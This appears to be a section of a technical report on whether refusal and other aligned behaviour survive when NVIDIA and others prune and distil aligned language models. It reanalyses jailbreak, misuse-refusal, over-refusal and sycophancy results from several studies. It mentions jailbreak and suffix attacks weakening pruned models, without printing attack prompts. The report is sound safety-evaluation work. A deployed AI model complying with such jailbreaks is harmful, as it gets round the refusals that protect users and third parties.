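Several released models, including Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, follow route B, in which the developer prunes a larger model (the parent) that is already aligned. The best-documented examples all come from NVIDIA. Because these models can inherit alignment directly, comparing them with their parents should show how much of it survives.

Refusal rates would make the most useful comparison, but NVIDIA's main benchmark tables for these pairs of models include no refusal or jailbreak test. The closest published evidence is the model card for *Llama-3_1-Nemotron-51B-instruct*, which NVIDIA made by compressing Meta's aligned Llama 3.1 70B. In the card, NVIDIA warns that the model "demonstrates weakness to alignment-breaking attacks" and advises users to add separate safeguards. The card lists the same safety tests as the one for the aligned Minitron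 8B, and neither gives scores. It also gives no figure for the parent, so the weakness may have come from Llama 3.1 70B rather than from compression.

### How NVIDIA aligned the 12B parent

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) covers all of route B for one model, from aligning a 12B parent to repairing the 9B model pruned from it. Both are hybrid models that use Mamba layers in place of most attention layers. A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of looking back at each one, so long answers need less memory.

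NVIDIA first trained the 12B model by SFT on about 80 billion tokens, in three stages. The first stage covered every subject but made the model worse at calling software tools, probably because NVIDIA had joined many examples into very long sequences. The second stage fixed this by training on examples that were not joined together. The third added long documents and examples in which the reasoning stops early.

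Later training split into branches with different aims. For instruction-following, NVIDIA took 16,000 prompts from real chats, added IFEval-style instructions, and used a program to reward answers that followed them. This raised the IFEval score considerably. DPO improved tool use. For conversation, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers.

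Reasoning and chat pulled against each other, so NVIDIA merged a version of the model that was strong at reasoning with one that was strong at chat:

w = (1 − α) w_reasoning + α w_chat

Each weight in the merged model is an average of the two versions' weights, weighted by α, and values of α around 0.5 gave a good balance. The aligned 12B model scored 89.8 on IFEval (strict, scored per instruction) and 74 on Arena-Hard.

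Only 2,000 of the about 11.5 million SFT examples were for safety. They included both harmful and harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and NVIDIA used classifiers to check that they were safe. The model may have learned more about refusal from its conversation data, which included about 550,000 prompts from WildChat. The EASE study took malicious test prompts from the same collection.

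### From 12B to 9B

The 12B model's weights take up 22.9 GiB, slightly more than the memory of the GPU NVIDIA wanted to run it on. NVIDIA therefore cut both depth and width. To rank the layers, it left out each one in turn, removed the one whose absence changed the model's output least, and repeated the process. It ranked neurons and hidden channels with the Minitron scores.

| | 12B parent | 9B model |
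|---|---|---|
| Layers | 62 | 56 |
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 4,480 |
| MLP width | 20,480 | 15,680 |

The two width cuts together remove a third of the weights in each remaining MLP.

NVIDIA chose this shape for its reasoning scores. After 6 billion tokens of distillation, versions with 52, 54 and 56 layers averaged 44.9%, 47.4% and 51.5% on reasoning tests, so NVIDIA kept 56 layers. It then compared three combinations of widths and took the one with the best reasoning average. For the distillation data, it used 70% alignment data and 30% ordinary pretraining text, because this mixture scored slightly higher in mathematics (58.5%) than an equal mixture (57.5%) or a 90/10 mixture (57.2%). These trials did not measure instruction-following or refusal, which other choices might have preserved better.

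### The order of the repair stages

The 12B model was the teacher during distillation, and forward KL was the only loss. NVIDIA plots the later results as curves, and the table gives the direction of the changes NVIDIA describes. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Step | Training | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove six layers, distil on about 60 billion tokens | Repair after depth pruning |
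| 2 | Narrow the network, distil on about 76 billion tokens | Repair after width pruning |
| 3–4 | DPO, then GRPO | Function calling and IFEval rise, MMLU-Pro falls |
| 5 | Distil on about 0.4 billion tokens | MMLU-Pro recovers |
| 6 | RLHF | Arena-Hard rises, other scores fall |
| 7 | Average the weights from steps 5 and 6 | The lost scores recover |

NVIDIA calls DPO and GRPO critical for function calling and instruction-following. Distillation from an aligned teacher was apparently not enough, even though most of the distillation text was alignment data. But steps 3 and 4 repeat types of training the parent had already received, and they may have taught the 9B model new skills as well as restoring old ones. The finished model's IFEval score therefore doesn't measure what survived pruning.

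The order of the training steps probably matters. In the *ShortOPD* experiments, GRPO failed on a freshly pruned model because almost none of its answers earned a reward. NVIDIA used GRPO only after about 136 billion tokens of distillation, when the model could already answer many questions correctly. Step 5 used the parent model to correct damage from reinforcement learning. It took only about 0.3% as many tokens as the earlier distillation, which suggests that the lost knowledge was still mostly in the weights.

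These results show that the sequence works, but not how much each step contributes. The training method, data and text length often change together between steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. A different order might have needed fewer steps.

NVIDIA also pruned the unaligned 12B base model to 9B and distilled it on about 480 billion tokens of pretraining text. Giving this 9B base model the full alignment recipe would have shown whether starting from an aligned parent produces a better small model than aligning after compression. The published results for the 9B base model cover only knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and long documents.

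The effect on refusal is especially uncertain because the distillation data probably contained very few safety examples. The main distillation runs used all the tool-calling examples and a sample of those on other subjects. If that sample kept the original proportions, fewer than one in 5,000 alignment examples concerned safety. In the experiments by Dhoka and colleagues, the safety pool that restored refusal supplied about a sixth of the training tokens. But NVIDIA trained on more than 100,000 times as many tokens, so even a tiny share of safety data could have provided more training in refusal.

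### A second compression, to 4B

Nemotron 3 Nano 4B has been through this process twice, since its parent, the 9B model, was itself a product of it. NVIDIA used the framework from *Nemotron Elastic* (2025), which trains a small extra network, called a router, during distillation to select what to cut. Given a target of 4 billion parameters, the router reduced the layers from 56 to 42, the hidden size from 4,480 to 3,136 and the MLP width from 15,680 to 12,544. It also removed a quarter of the Mamba heads.

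The 4B model was distilled from the 9B parent on 213 billion tokens and then went through two new stages of SFT. According to NVIDIA, the second was a smaller stage "to reinforce safety behaviors". NVIDIA did not say whether refusal had weakened during compression, but it evidently did not rely only on safety behaviors inherited from the parent. Three stages of reinforcement learning followed, two of them on instruction-following, so the model's IFEval and IFBench scores also reflect training after compression.

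Putting safety training before reinforcement learning is somewhat risky because later training on other tasks can weaken refusal. NVIDIA increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model at each reinforcement-learning stage, which may have limited that weakening. Refusal rates measured before compression, after distillation and after the safety stage would show how much of the refusal behavior survived compression and how much NVIDIA had to retrain.

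### How Puzzle chooses a block for each layer

Minitron usually gives every layer the same width. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA method that can cut each layer differently. NVIDIA used it to make the 51B model from the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B.

For each layer, Puzzle prepares a set of more efficient replacements. It can reduce the number of key-value heads (the parts that store information about earlier tokens) in the attention block, replace the block with a single matrix, or remove it. It can keep between 10% and 87% of the MLP's neurons, replace the MLP with a single matrix, or remove it. Including the original blocks, each layer has 6 attention options and 9 MLP options, which gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

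To narrow an MLP, Puzzle ranks neurons by the size of their activations multiplied by the size of their outgoing weights, much like the best score in the comparison by Lim and colleagues. It then trains each replacement separately to copy the original block. The loss is

L = MSE(o_parent, o_child) / MSE(o_parent, 0)

where o_parent and o_child are the two blocks' outputs for the same input and MSE is the mean squared error. A perfect copy has a loss of 0, and a block that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1. Since every replacement receives its input from the intact parent, NVIDIA can train them all in parallel.

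Next, Puzzle puts one replacement at a time into the otherwise intact parent and measures the KL divergence from the parent's predictions. This gives a damage score d_ij for replacement j in layer i. A standard optimisation program then finds the choices that

minimise Σ_i Σ_j d_ij x_ij, with Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every layer i

where x_ij is 1 if the program chooses that replacement and 0 otherwise. The solution must also stay within limits on memory and running time.

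An invented model with two layers shows why an uneven cut can be better. The running time must not exceed 12 milliseconds.

| Choice | Time (ms) | Damage in layer 1 | Damage in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full layer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow it by half | 6 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Skip it | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With both layers narrowed, the runtime is 12 milliseconds and the quality loss is 0.07. Keeping layer 1 unchanged and skipping layer 2 lowers the runtime to 11 milliseconds and the loss to 0.05. In the real 51B model, Puzzle left layers 16 to 42 at full capacity and cut layers before and after them.

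Adding up the damage from each replacement assumes that one replacement does not make another more harmful, which is only roughly true. The chosen blocks have also never been used together. Bercovich and colleagues therefore finish by distilling the whole model, with the unmodified parent as teacher.

### What Puzzle preserved before and after distillation

The next table shows how the 51B model changed during this last step. Next-token loss trains the model on the actual text without the teacher. The combined loss trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities and the direction of the teacher's internal activations.

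| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned parent | 81.66 | 8.93 |
| 51B, before whole-model distillation | 78.39 | 8.67 |
| 51B, next-token loss, 5 billion tokens | 78.55 | 7.71 |
| 51B, KL loss, 5 billion tokens | 79.33 | 8.68 |
| 51B, combined loss, 5 billion tokens | 79.61 | 8.87 |
| 51B, combined loss, 45 billion tokens | 80.20 | 8.99 |

The assembled model kept 97% of its parent's MT-Bench score before any whole-model training. Distillation then raised its score to the parent's level, and human judges in a blind test found the two models comparable. The compressed model had no separate alignment stage, although the distillation data included chat.

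Much of this conversational ability seems to come from the parent model. In another trial, Bercovich and colleagues trained and selected the blocks using only Project Gutenberg books, most of them literary, and skipped whole-model distillation. The model still scored 7.98 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.61 when they used more varied text. Old books contain few examples of how an assistant should answer, so most of that score must come from the parent's remaining weights and from copying its activations.

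The table also compares training losses from the same starting point and with the same number of tokens, which these reports rarely do. Training without the teacher raised MMLU slightly but lowered MT-Bench by almost a point. Matching the teacher's probabilities prevented that drop. Refusal may be harder to protect. Budathoki and colleagues found that harmless training data weakened it with or without a teacher, although their teachers may have lost some refusals themselves.

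The 51B model is large and keeps almost three-quarters of its parent's parameters. A harder test is the model that Bercovich and colleagues cut from the aligned Llama 3.1 8B to run as fast as Llama 3.2 3B. Distillation restored most of the conversational quality this model lost in the cut, but little of the factual knowledge. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.34 to 7.29 with the cut and returned to 8.25 after distillation, while its MMLU score fell from 69.4 to 65.3 and recovered only to 65.5.

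### What light alignment added

Bercovich and colleagues also cut Llama 3.3 70B, another aligned model, to 49 billion parameters. The resulting model, Nemotron-49B-Base, could already hold a conversation, despite the "Base" in its name. They then gave it instruction tuning and RLHF on just 25 million tokens.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, aligned parent | 81.66 | 8.84 | 71.7 |
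| 49B after distillation | 81.03 | 8.77 | 65.8 |
| 49B after light alignment | 80.98 | 9.21 | 82.1 |

After distillation alone, the model retained 92% of its parent's score on Arena-Hard and 99% on MT-Bench. Light alignment raised its Arena-Hard score by 16 points, to well above the parent's, and left its MMLU score almost unchanged.

The 49B model's final Arena-Hard score is 115% of its 70B parent's, so it reflects some behaviour that the model did not inherit. Bercovich and colleagues did not report giving the parent the same extra training, which might have raised its score just as much. Still, the result shows that a compressed aligned model can respond strongly to a small amount of new training. Refusal could also respond strongly if the new data covered it, but the published scores measure only knowledge and chat.

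### Puzzle models of 2026

NVIDIA has since applied Puzzle to mixture-of-experts models, whose parallel MLPs are called experts. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA cut OpenAI's aligned gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters. The team removed a quarter of the experts and limited how far back some attention layers can attend. They then distilled the model on 84 billion tokens of the parent's answers and trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general reasoning.

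Users can set how much the model reasons before answering. The table compares the two models at each setting and lists the average length of their answers on seven tests.

| Reasoning effort | IFBench, 120B parent | IFBench, 88B model | Tokens per answer, parent | Tokens per answer, 88B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.8 | 67.0 | 13,050 | 14,280 |
| Medium | 58.7 | 63.4 | 3,050 | 4,790 |
| Low | 43.7 | 56.2 | 1,350 | 1,730 |

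The smaller 88B model follows instructions better than the larger model at every effort setting, with the largest gap at low effort. Compression is unlikely to be the reason, because the 88B model also had extra reinforcement learning and writes longer answers, either of which could improve its score. Some abilities declined. For example, accuracy on a test of reasoning over long documents fell from 46.8% to 40.8% at high effort.

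The descriptions of the distillation prompts and the reinforcement-learning tasks mention reasoning and instruction-following but not harmful requests. If pruning weakened refusal, this training may have done little to restore it.

*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a July release that is closer to width pruning. NVIDIA cut Nemotron 3 Super from 121 billion parameters to 75 billion while keeping all 88 layers and every expert. The experts kept an average of 60% of their neurons, and each token now uses about half as many experts. NVIDIA made the cuts in three rounds, with distillation after each, so that Puzzle could rescore the blocks in the partly compressed model.

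| Test | 121B parent | 75B model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (whole prompts) | 73.4 | 71.9 | 98% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 56.6 | 56.6 | 100% |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8 | 82.4 | 98% |
| SWE-Bench (software engineering) | 59.5 | 56.9 | 96% |

These retention figures are better evidence of what survives compression than those for the 88B model, because the only reinforcement learning after compression was for software engineering and had little effect. The first long distillation run after the final pruning step had already raised scores on most groups of tests above 97% of the parent's. No later stage was devoted to instruction-following, so it came mainly from the remaining weights and from distillation. However, 70% of the distillation data were SFT examples, so the model may have relearned some of this behaviour rather than kept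 it.

Cutting in three rounds instead of one raised the average score on a set of benchmarks by 0.6 points but lowered IFBench from 71.8 to 71.3. The IFBench difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that cutting more gradually protects instruction-following in particular. Performance fell more on open-ended chat than on checkable instructions.

NVIDIA does not use route B for all its new models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes two models that learned from larger base models during pretraining and were aligned afterwards. For Super, NVIDIA trained several specialised teachers, including one for alignment, and used on-policy distillation to combine their abilities in the released model.

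## Independent tests of compressed models

NVIDIA's benchmark tables don't cover refusal, but the company released the weights of many of its compressed models, so outsiders can test it. The broadest such test, *UniComp*, from University College London and the University of Tübingen, compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. The width-pruned Minitron 4B scored 84% as high as the original model on safety. That figure averages three very different results, and it almost certainly compares a base model with an aligned one.

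### Methods and retention scores

The main tests started from the aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Wanda and SparseGPT set half of the individual weights to zero. The zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix or follow a "2:4" pattern, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and runs faster on some chips. AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant are forms of quantization. Minitron and Low-Rank Clone build a smaller network from the original and then train it by distillation.

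For each group of tests, the researchers averaged the ratios of compressed to original scores:

S = (100/N) Σ_i (compressed score on test i / original score on test i)

The table shows the two Minitron models, Low-Rank Clone's 4B model, and Llama after Wanda pruning removed half its weights without a fixed pattern. Scores are relative to Qwen for Low-Rank Clone and to Llama for the others, and a score of 100 means no change on average.

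| Retention (%) | Minitron-Width | Minitron-Depth | Low-Rank Clone | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 92 | 92 | 84 |
| Reasoning | 61 | 47 | 57 | 40 |
| Instruction-following (IFBench) | 45 | 49 | 91 | 73 |
| Truthfulness | 54 | 71 | 96 | 89 |
| Safety | 84 | 86 | 72 | 101 |

The knowledge scores hold up fairly well after a correction for guessing. Minitron-Width scored 58.0% on MMLU and the original scored 61.4%, so it kept about 91% of the original's margin over chance. The average reasoning score overstates how much the model retained. One of the three tests in that average, GPQA-Diamond, has four options per question, and Minitron-Width scored 25.25%, which is chance but was counted as 76% retention. On the two mathematics tests alone, the model retained 54%.

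The IFBench score needs a larger correction. Minitron-Width passed 38 of 300 prompts and the original model passed 85, which gives 45% retention (95% confidence interval 29% to 60%). But Llama pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern passed 37 prompts, even though it scored 4.4% on GSM8K and close to chance on MMLU, so a badly broken model can pass about 12% of the prompts. Subtracting those 37 prompts from both scores lowers Minitron-Width's retention to about 2%. Minitron-Depth passed 42 prompts, but the difference is too small to distinguish it from Minitron-Width.

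### What the 84% safety score contains

The safety score is the average of three ratios, which cover jailbreaks, over-refusal on XSTest (where a higher score means less over-refusal), and misuse refusal. The next table shows the calculation for Minitron-Width and GPTQ-quantized Llama.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron-Width | Ratio | GPTQ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | 86.97 | 87.90 | 1.011 | 37.00 | 0.425 |
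| Over-refusal test | 57.0 | 63.0 | 1.105 | 62.0 | 1.088 |
| Misuse refusal | 86.97 | 35.60 | 0.409 | 88.67 | 1.020 |
| Average ratio | | | 0.842 | | 0.844 |

Minitron-Width refused only 36% of plainly harmful requests, while the original model refused 87%. Its safety score was still 84% because the other two ratios in the score were above 1. The GPTQ model showed the opposite pattern, refusing plainly harmful requests as often as the original but apparently complying with most jailbreaks, yet its safety score was almost the same.

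Of the three results, only misuse refusal looks dependable. A small classifier decided whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. It agreed with them on all 13 misuse cases and 10 of 12 over-refusal cases, but on only 8 of 13 jailbreak cases (61.5%). With so few cases, the true agreement on jailbreaks could be from about 36% to 82%. In one error, the classifier marked as harmful a refusal written in "Leetspeak", with digits in place of letters.

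The researchers advise caution about the absolute jailbreak rates, but argue that comparisons between models are more reliable because the same judge scored every model. That holds only if the judge makes similar errors on each model. Compression can change how often a model writes garbled or oddly formatted text, and this classifier failed on such text.

Another problem is that the 19 models, including the two originals, have only 11 different jailbreak scores, while their misuse scores all differ. Three compressed versions of Qwen score 35.00, and both Minitron models score 87.90. Seven of the 11 jailbreak scores also appear among the misuse scores, often for a different model. The test has 1,300 jailbreak prompts, and no whole number of them gives 86.97% or 87.90%. Some prompts may have gone unscored, but a copying error that put misuse scores in the jailbreak column would explain the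 whole pattern.

The over-refusal scores in *UniComp* conflict with the results of *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which audited 21 open models and found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.44% of harmless XSTest prompts. In *UniComp*, the same model scores 54.0. If that is the percentage of harmless prompts it answered, it refused 46%, about a hundred times the rate in the other study. The two studies used different judges and perhaps different selections of prompts, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

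### A base model compared with an aligned one

Pruning may not be the cause of Minitron-Width's low rate of misuse refusal. The width-pruned and depth-pruned checkpoints are both base models, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base* and *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base*, while the Llama 3.1 8B used as the reference was aligned.

*UniComp* reports using only aligned models unless otherwise stated, and it identifies the Minitron models simply as the open-source versions. The front page of its code repository doesn't name the checkpoints either. But the Minitron models it tested were probably base models, since NVIDIA released only base models with the Minitron paper, and the GSM8K scores also suggest this.

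| GSM8K score | NVIDIA, base model | Outside test | NVIDIA, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width-pruned | 41.2 | 51.6 | 79.8 |
| Depth-pruned | 16.8 | 30.0 | 71.1 |

The prompts differed, so the scores should not match exactly, but both outside results are much closer to the base models' scores than to the aligned models' scores. The depth-pruned model's outside result differs from its aligned score by 41 points.

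The two Minitron models also refused misuse requests at nearly identical rates, 35.60% and 35.95%, although their reasoning scores differed widely. If pruning damage had caused the low rates, the more damaged depth-pruned model would probably have refused less. One would expect similar rates from two models that started from the same base and had little or no refusal training. They may have had a small amount, since NVIDIA mixed "a small portion of question-answering, and alignment style data" into the distillation text.

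The researchers conclude that distillation after such heavy pruning does not reliably recover the original's behaviour. The Minitron results can't support that conclusion for refusal and instruction-following, because the teacher was a base model. To measure pruning's effect on refusal, the researchers would have to run the same misuse test on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If that model also refused about 36% of the requests, then pruning did not reduce refusal.

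### Pruned models that were aligned from the start

Wanda and SparseGPT avoid this problem because both worked directly on the aligned models. The results below come from models with no recovery training.

| Test and model | Original | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse refusal, Llama | 87.0 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| Misuse refusal, Qwen | 91.0 | 85.9 | 81.9 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
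| Jailbreak resistance, Llama | 87.0 | 91.0 | 87.1 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Jailbreak resistance, Qwen | 87.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 81.9 | 81.9 |

Llama kept most of its misuse refusal after Wanda removed half its weights without a fixed pattern. The clearest comparison is with Minitron-Width. Averaged over knowledge, multilingual, reasoning and instruction tests, Minitron-Width kept 67% of the original's performance and the Wanda model kept 66%. But the Wanda model refused 78% of plainly harmful requests, while Minitron-Width refused 36%. General damage can't explain this difference, since both models lost about the same share of performance. The most likely reason is that only the Wanda model started out as an aligned model.

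Llama did very poorly on other tasks after 2:4 pruning with Wanda, so part of its 59.5% refusal rate may consist of garbled answers that the classifier marked as safe. The Qwen models are better evidence that refusal survives pruning, because they could still write coherent answers. After Wanda removed half its weights, Qwen scored 75.8% on GSM8K and refused 86% of the misuse requests.

Qwen's jailbreak score fell from 87 to 35, but this drop needs confirmation because the score is back at 82 under the harsher 2:4 pattern, and these are among the values that repeat. If the drop is real, it is alarming. Qwen's misuse refusal barely moved, and jailbreaks could well expose damage that plain requests miss. Chhabra and Khalili found a milder version of this in pruned Llama models, whose refusal weakened more under a suffix attack than on plain requests.

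An earlier comparison by Hong et al., *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), was less favourable to pruning. They reported that removing half of a model's weights significantly reduced its trustworthiness, while 4-bit quantization preserved it. They also warned that tests on harmless tasks could not reveal the loss.

Neither set of results applies directly to width pruning. Wanda and SparseGPT set individual weights to zero but leave the layers at full width, so the pruned Llama takes up as much disk space as the original. Width pruning deletes whole neurons, which leaves far less choice over which weights to keep.

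### Performance as a predictor of safety

*UniComp* is best known for finding that a compressed model's general performance does not predict its safety. The study ranked 17 combinations of method and model by retained performance and by safety score, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation for safety was −0.04. Correlations with performance were also not significant for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33), but they were significant for truthfulness (0.73), robustness (0.86) and ethics (0.90).

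With only seventeen combinations, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.04 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The larger problem is that the safety score includes the doubtful jailbreak and over-refusal results.

In calculations for this report from the published results, the average of the four performance scores has a correlation of −0.04 with the full safety score, which matches the published figure. Its correlation with retained misuse refusal alone is 0.83, or 0.80 without the two Minitron models.

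Among these models, those that kept more of their general ability also tended to keep more of their refusal of plain harmful requests. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that refusal depends largely on abilities the model also uses for other tasks. The lack of correlation comes from the jailbreak and over-refusal results. It may reflect a real difference between kinds of safety, or it may come from errors in the data.

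The researchers are still right to advise measuring safety directly. A correlation describes a trend across many models, but Minitron-Width and the Wanda model show how far two models with equal performance can differ in safety. Performance scores also don't show whether anyone aligned the model.

### Low-Rank Clone

Low-Rank Clone offers a way to narrow an aligned model without discarding any of its channels outright. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, call this soft pruning. Instead of keeping some hidden channels and deleting the others, it makes each new channel a mixture of all the old ones:

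W_student = W_teacher P

W_teacher is one of the teacher's weight matrices, and P has one row for each of the teacher's hidden channels and one column for each of the student's. Ordinary pruning is the special case in which every column of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 1 and 4 on three hidden channels, and the student has room for two. Deleting the third channel removes the largest weight and leaves 2 and 1. If P instead adds half of the third channel to the first and a quarter to the second, the third channel contributes to both new weights, which are 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.

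Mistral calculates its mixture of channels before distillation, whereas Hao and colleagues learn P during it. The teacher's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the P matrices and a few normalisation weights. The loss has three parts:

L = L_KL + L_LM + α L_clone

L_KL trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, and L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss. L_clone, weighted by α, is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's activations inside each attention block and MLP. After training, the student keeps only the finished small matrices and runs like any other model.

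The method leaves the MLP width unchanged, so every neuron in the teacher has a counterpart in the student. The counterparts seem to keep similar roles. Hao and colleagues found the 50 neurons most active when a teacher answered factual questions, then switched off their counterparts in the student. The student's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, whereas switching off 50 random neurons had no effect. If neurons that support refusal carry over in the same way, soft pruning might protect alignment better than deleting neurons does, but nobody has tested this.

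The 4B clone of Qwen2.5 7B passed 82 IFBench prompts and its teacher passed 90, so the clone retained 91% of the teacher's score, with an interval of 68% to 114%. The clone refused 81.2% of misuse requests, and the teacher refused 91.0%. *UniComp* attributes the clone's advantage over Minitron in instruction-following to soft pruning, and notes that Low-Rank Clone needed only a tenth as many training tokens.

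The models in that comparison differ in more than soft pruning. Low-Rank Clone had an aligned Qwen teacher, while the Minitron models had an unaligned Llama teacher. Hao and colleagues also gave their models SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations, after distillation, but the Minitron base models had no such stage. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if soft pruning had no effect.

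Two smaller clones, both from aligned teachers, did much worse on IFBench. A 1.7B clone passed 34 prompts, compared with 82 for its Qwen2.5 3B teacher, and a 1.5B clone passed 43, compared with 72 for its Llama 3.2 3B teacher. Both clones' scores are close to that of a broken model. Soft pruning from an aligned teacher therefore doesn't guarantee that the clone will still follow instructions, even when knowledge retention is about 90%.

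The 4B clone's misuse refusal is more encouraging, because Hao and colleagues describe no safety stage in its training. This result may be the best outside evidence that a narrowed student can keep most of an aligned teacher's refusal. The refusals could have come from the teacher's weights, its output probabilities, or refusals in the SFT conversations. Testing a clone before SFT would help separate these possibilities. The clone's jailbreak score was one of the three that were exactly 35.00, so it is weak evidence about harder attacks.

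### Truthfulness and sycophancy

Minitron-Width's scores were lowest for instruction-following, followed by truthfulness. The truthfulness score averages four ratios, one for each row of the table. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user instead of answering accurately, and a higher score here means less sycophancy.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron-Width | Minitron-Depth | Qwen2.5 7B | Low-Rank Clone |
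|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 51.8 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 58.0 | 49.3 |
| Claims checked against evidence | 66.8 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 47.5 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Minitron-Width retained 38% of the original's sycophancy score and Minitron-Depth 73%. The width-pruned model's lower score is surprising because it was better at reasoning. These tests require answers in a usable form, which base models often fail to give, so the low scores may reflect missing alignment as much as lost honesty. The ranking of the two models could then depend on small differences in how each one continues a prompt.

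The hallucination row averages four results, so it understates the large drop in one of them. Minitron-Width's TruthfulQA score fell from 50.9 to 14.2, while its other three scores rose slightly, to around 50. In Martra's pruned base models, the TruthfulQA score (MC2) rose instead, because of a scoring effect.

Low-Rank Clone's 96% for truthfulness also reflects both gains and losses. The compressed model scored higher than its teacher on hallucination overall, but its TruthfulQA score dropped from 69.9 to 49.7, and it kept only 85% of the teacher's score on questions answered from memory. Its sycophancy score fell by about a fifth.

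### Other outside tests

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas supports treating refusal and over-refusal separately. Across their 21 models, the correlation between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was −0.032. Airavata, a 7B model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on OR-Bench and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones.

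The audit also included a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its large R1 model. This student complied with 29.7% of harmful requests, about 185 times Qwen2.5 7B's rate. DeepSeek had started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, rather than the aligned Qwen2.5 7B. As with Minitron, much of the gap may exist because the student was never aligned, rather than because learning R1's reasoning removed refusal.

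Small models in general vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 aligned models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that 37% complied with more than half of direct harmful requests. Differences in training explained the variation better than size did. In most cases, models that had only SFT were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts that also had DPO. Many developers who align a pruned base model finish with preference optimisation, which could weaken the refusals learned during SFT if few of the answer pairs involve harmful requests.

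Llama 3.2 1B and 3B would make a better test case than Minitron, because Meta aligned both of them and also the 8B model it pruned them from. The outside evidence on this family covers ability more than safety. *UniComp* reports IFBench scores of 24.0 for the 3B model and 28.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, but this difference of 13 prompts out of 300 could easily be chance. *UniComp*'s published safety results don't cover Llama 3.2. Wang and colleagues included only two models above 5 billion parameters, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B, so their study doesn't compare small Llama models with the 8B original.

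Meta has released the weights of all three Llama models, so anyone could test them with the same harmful and harmless requests. But because Meta aligned each size separately, the results would not show how much of their refusal behavior the small models inherited.
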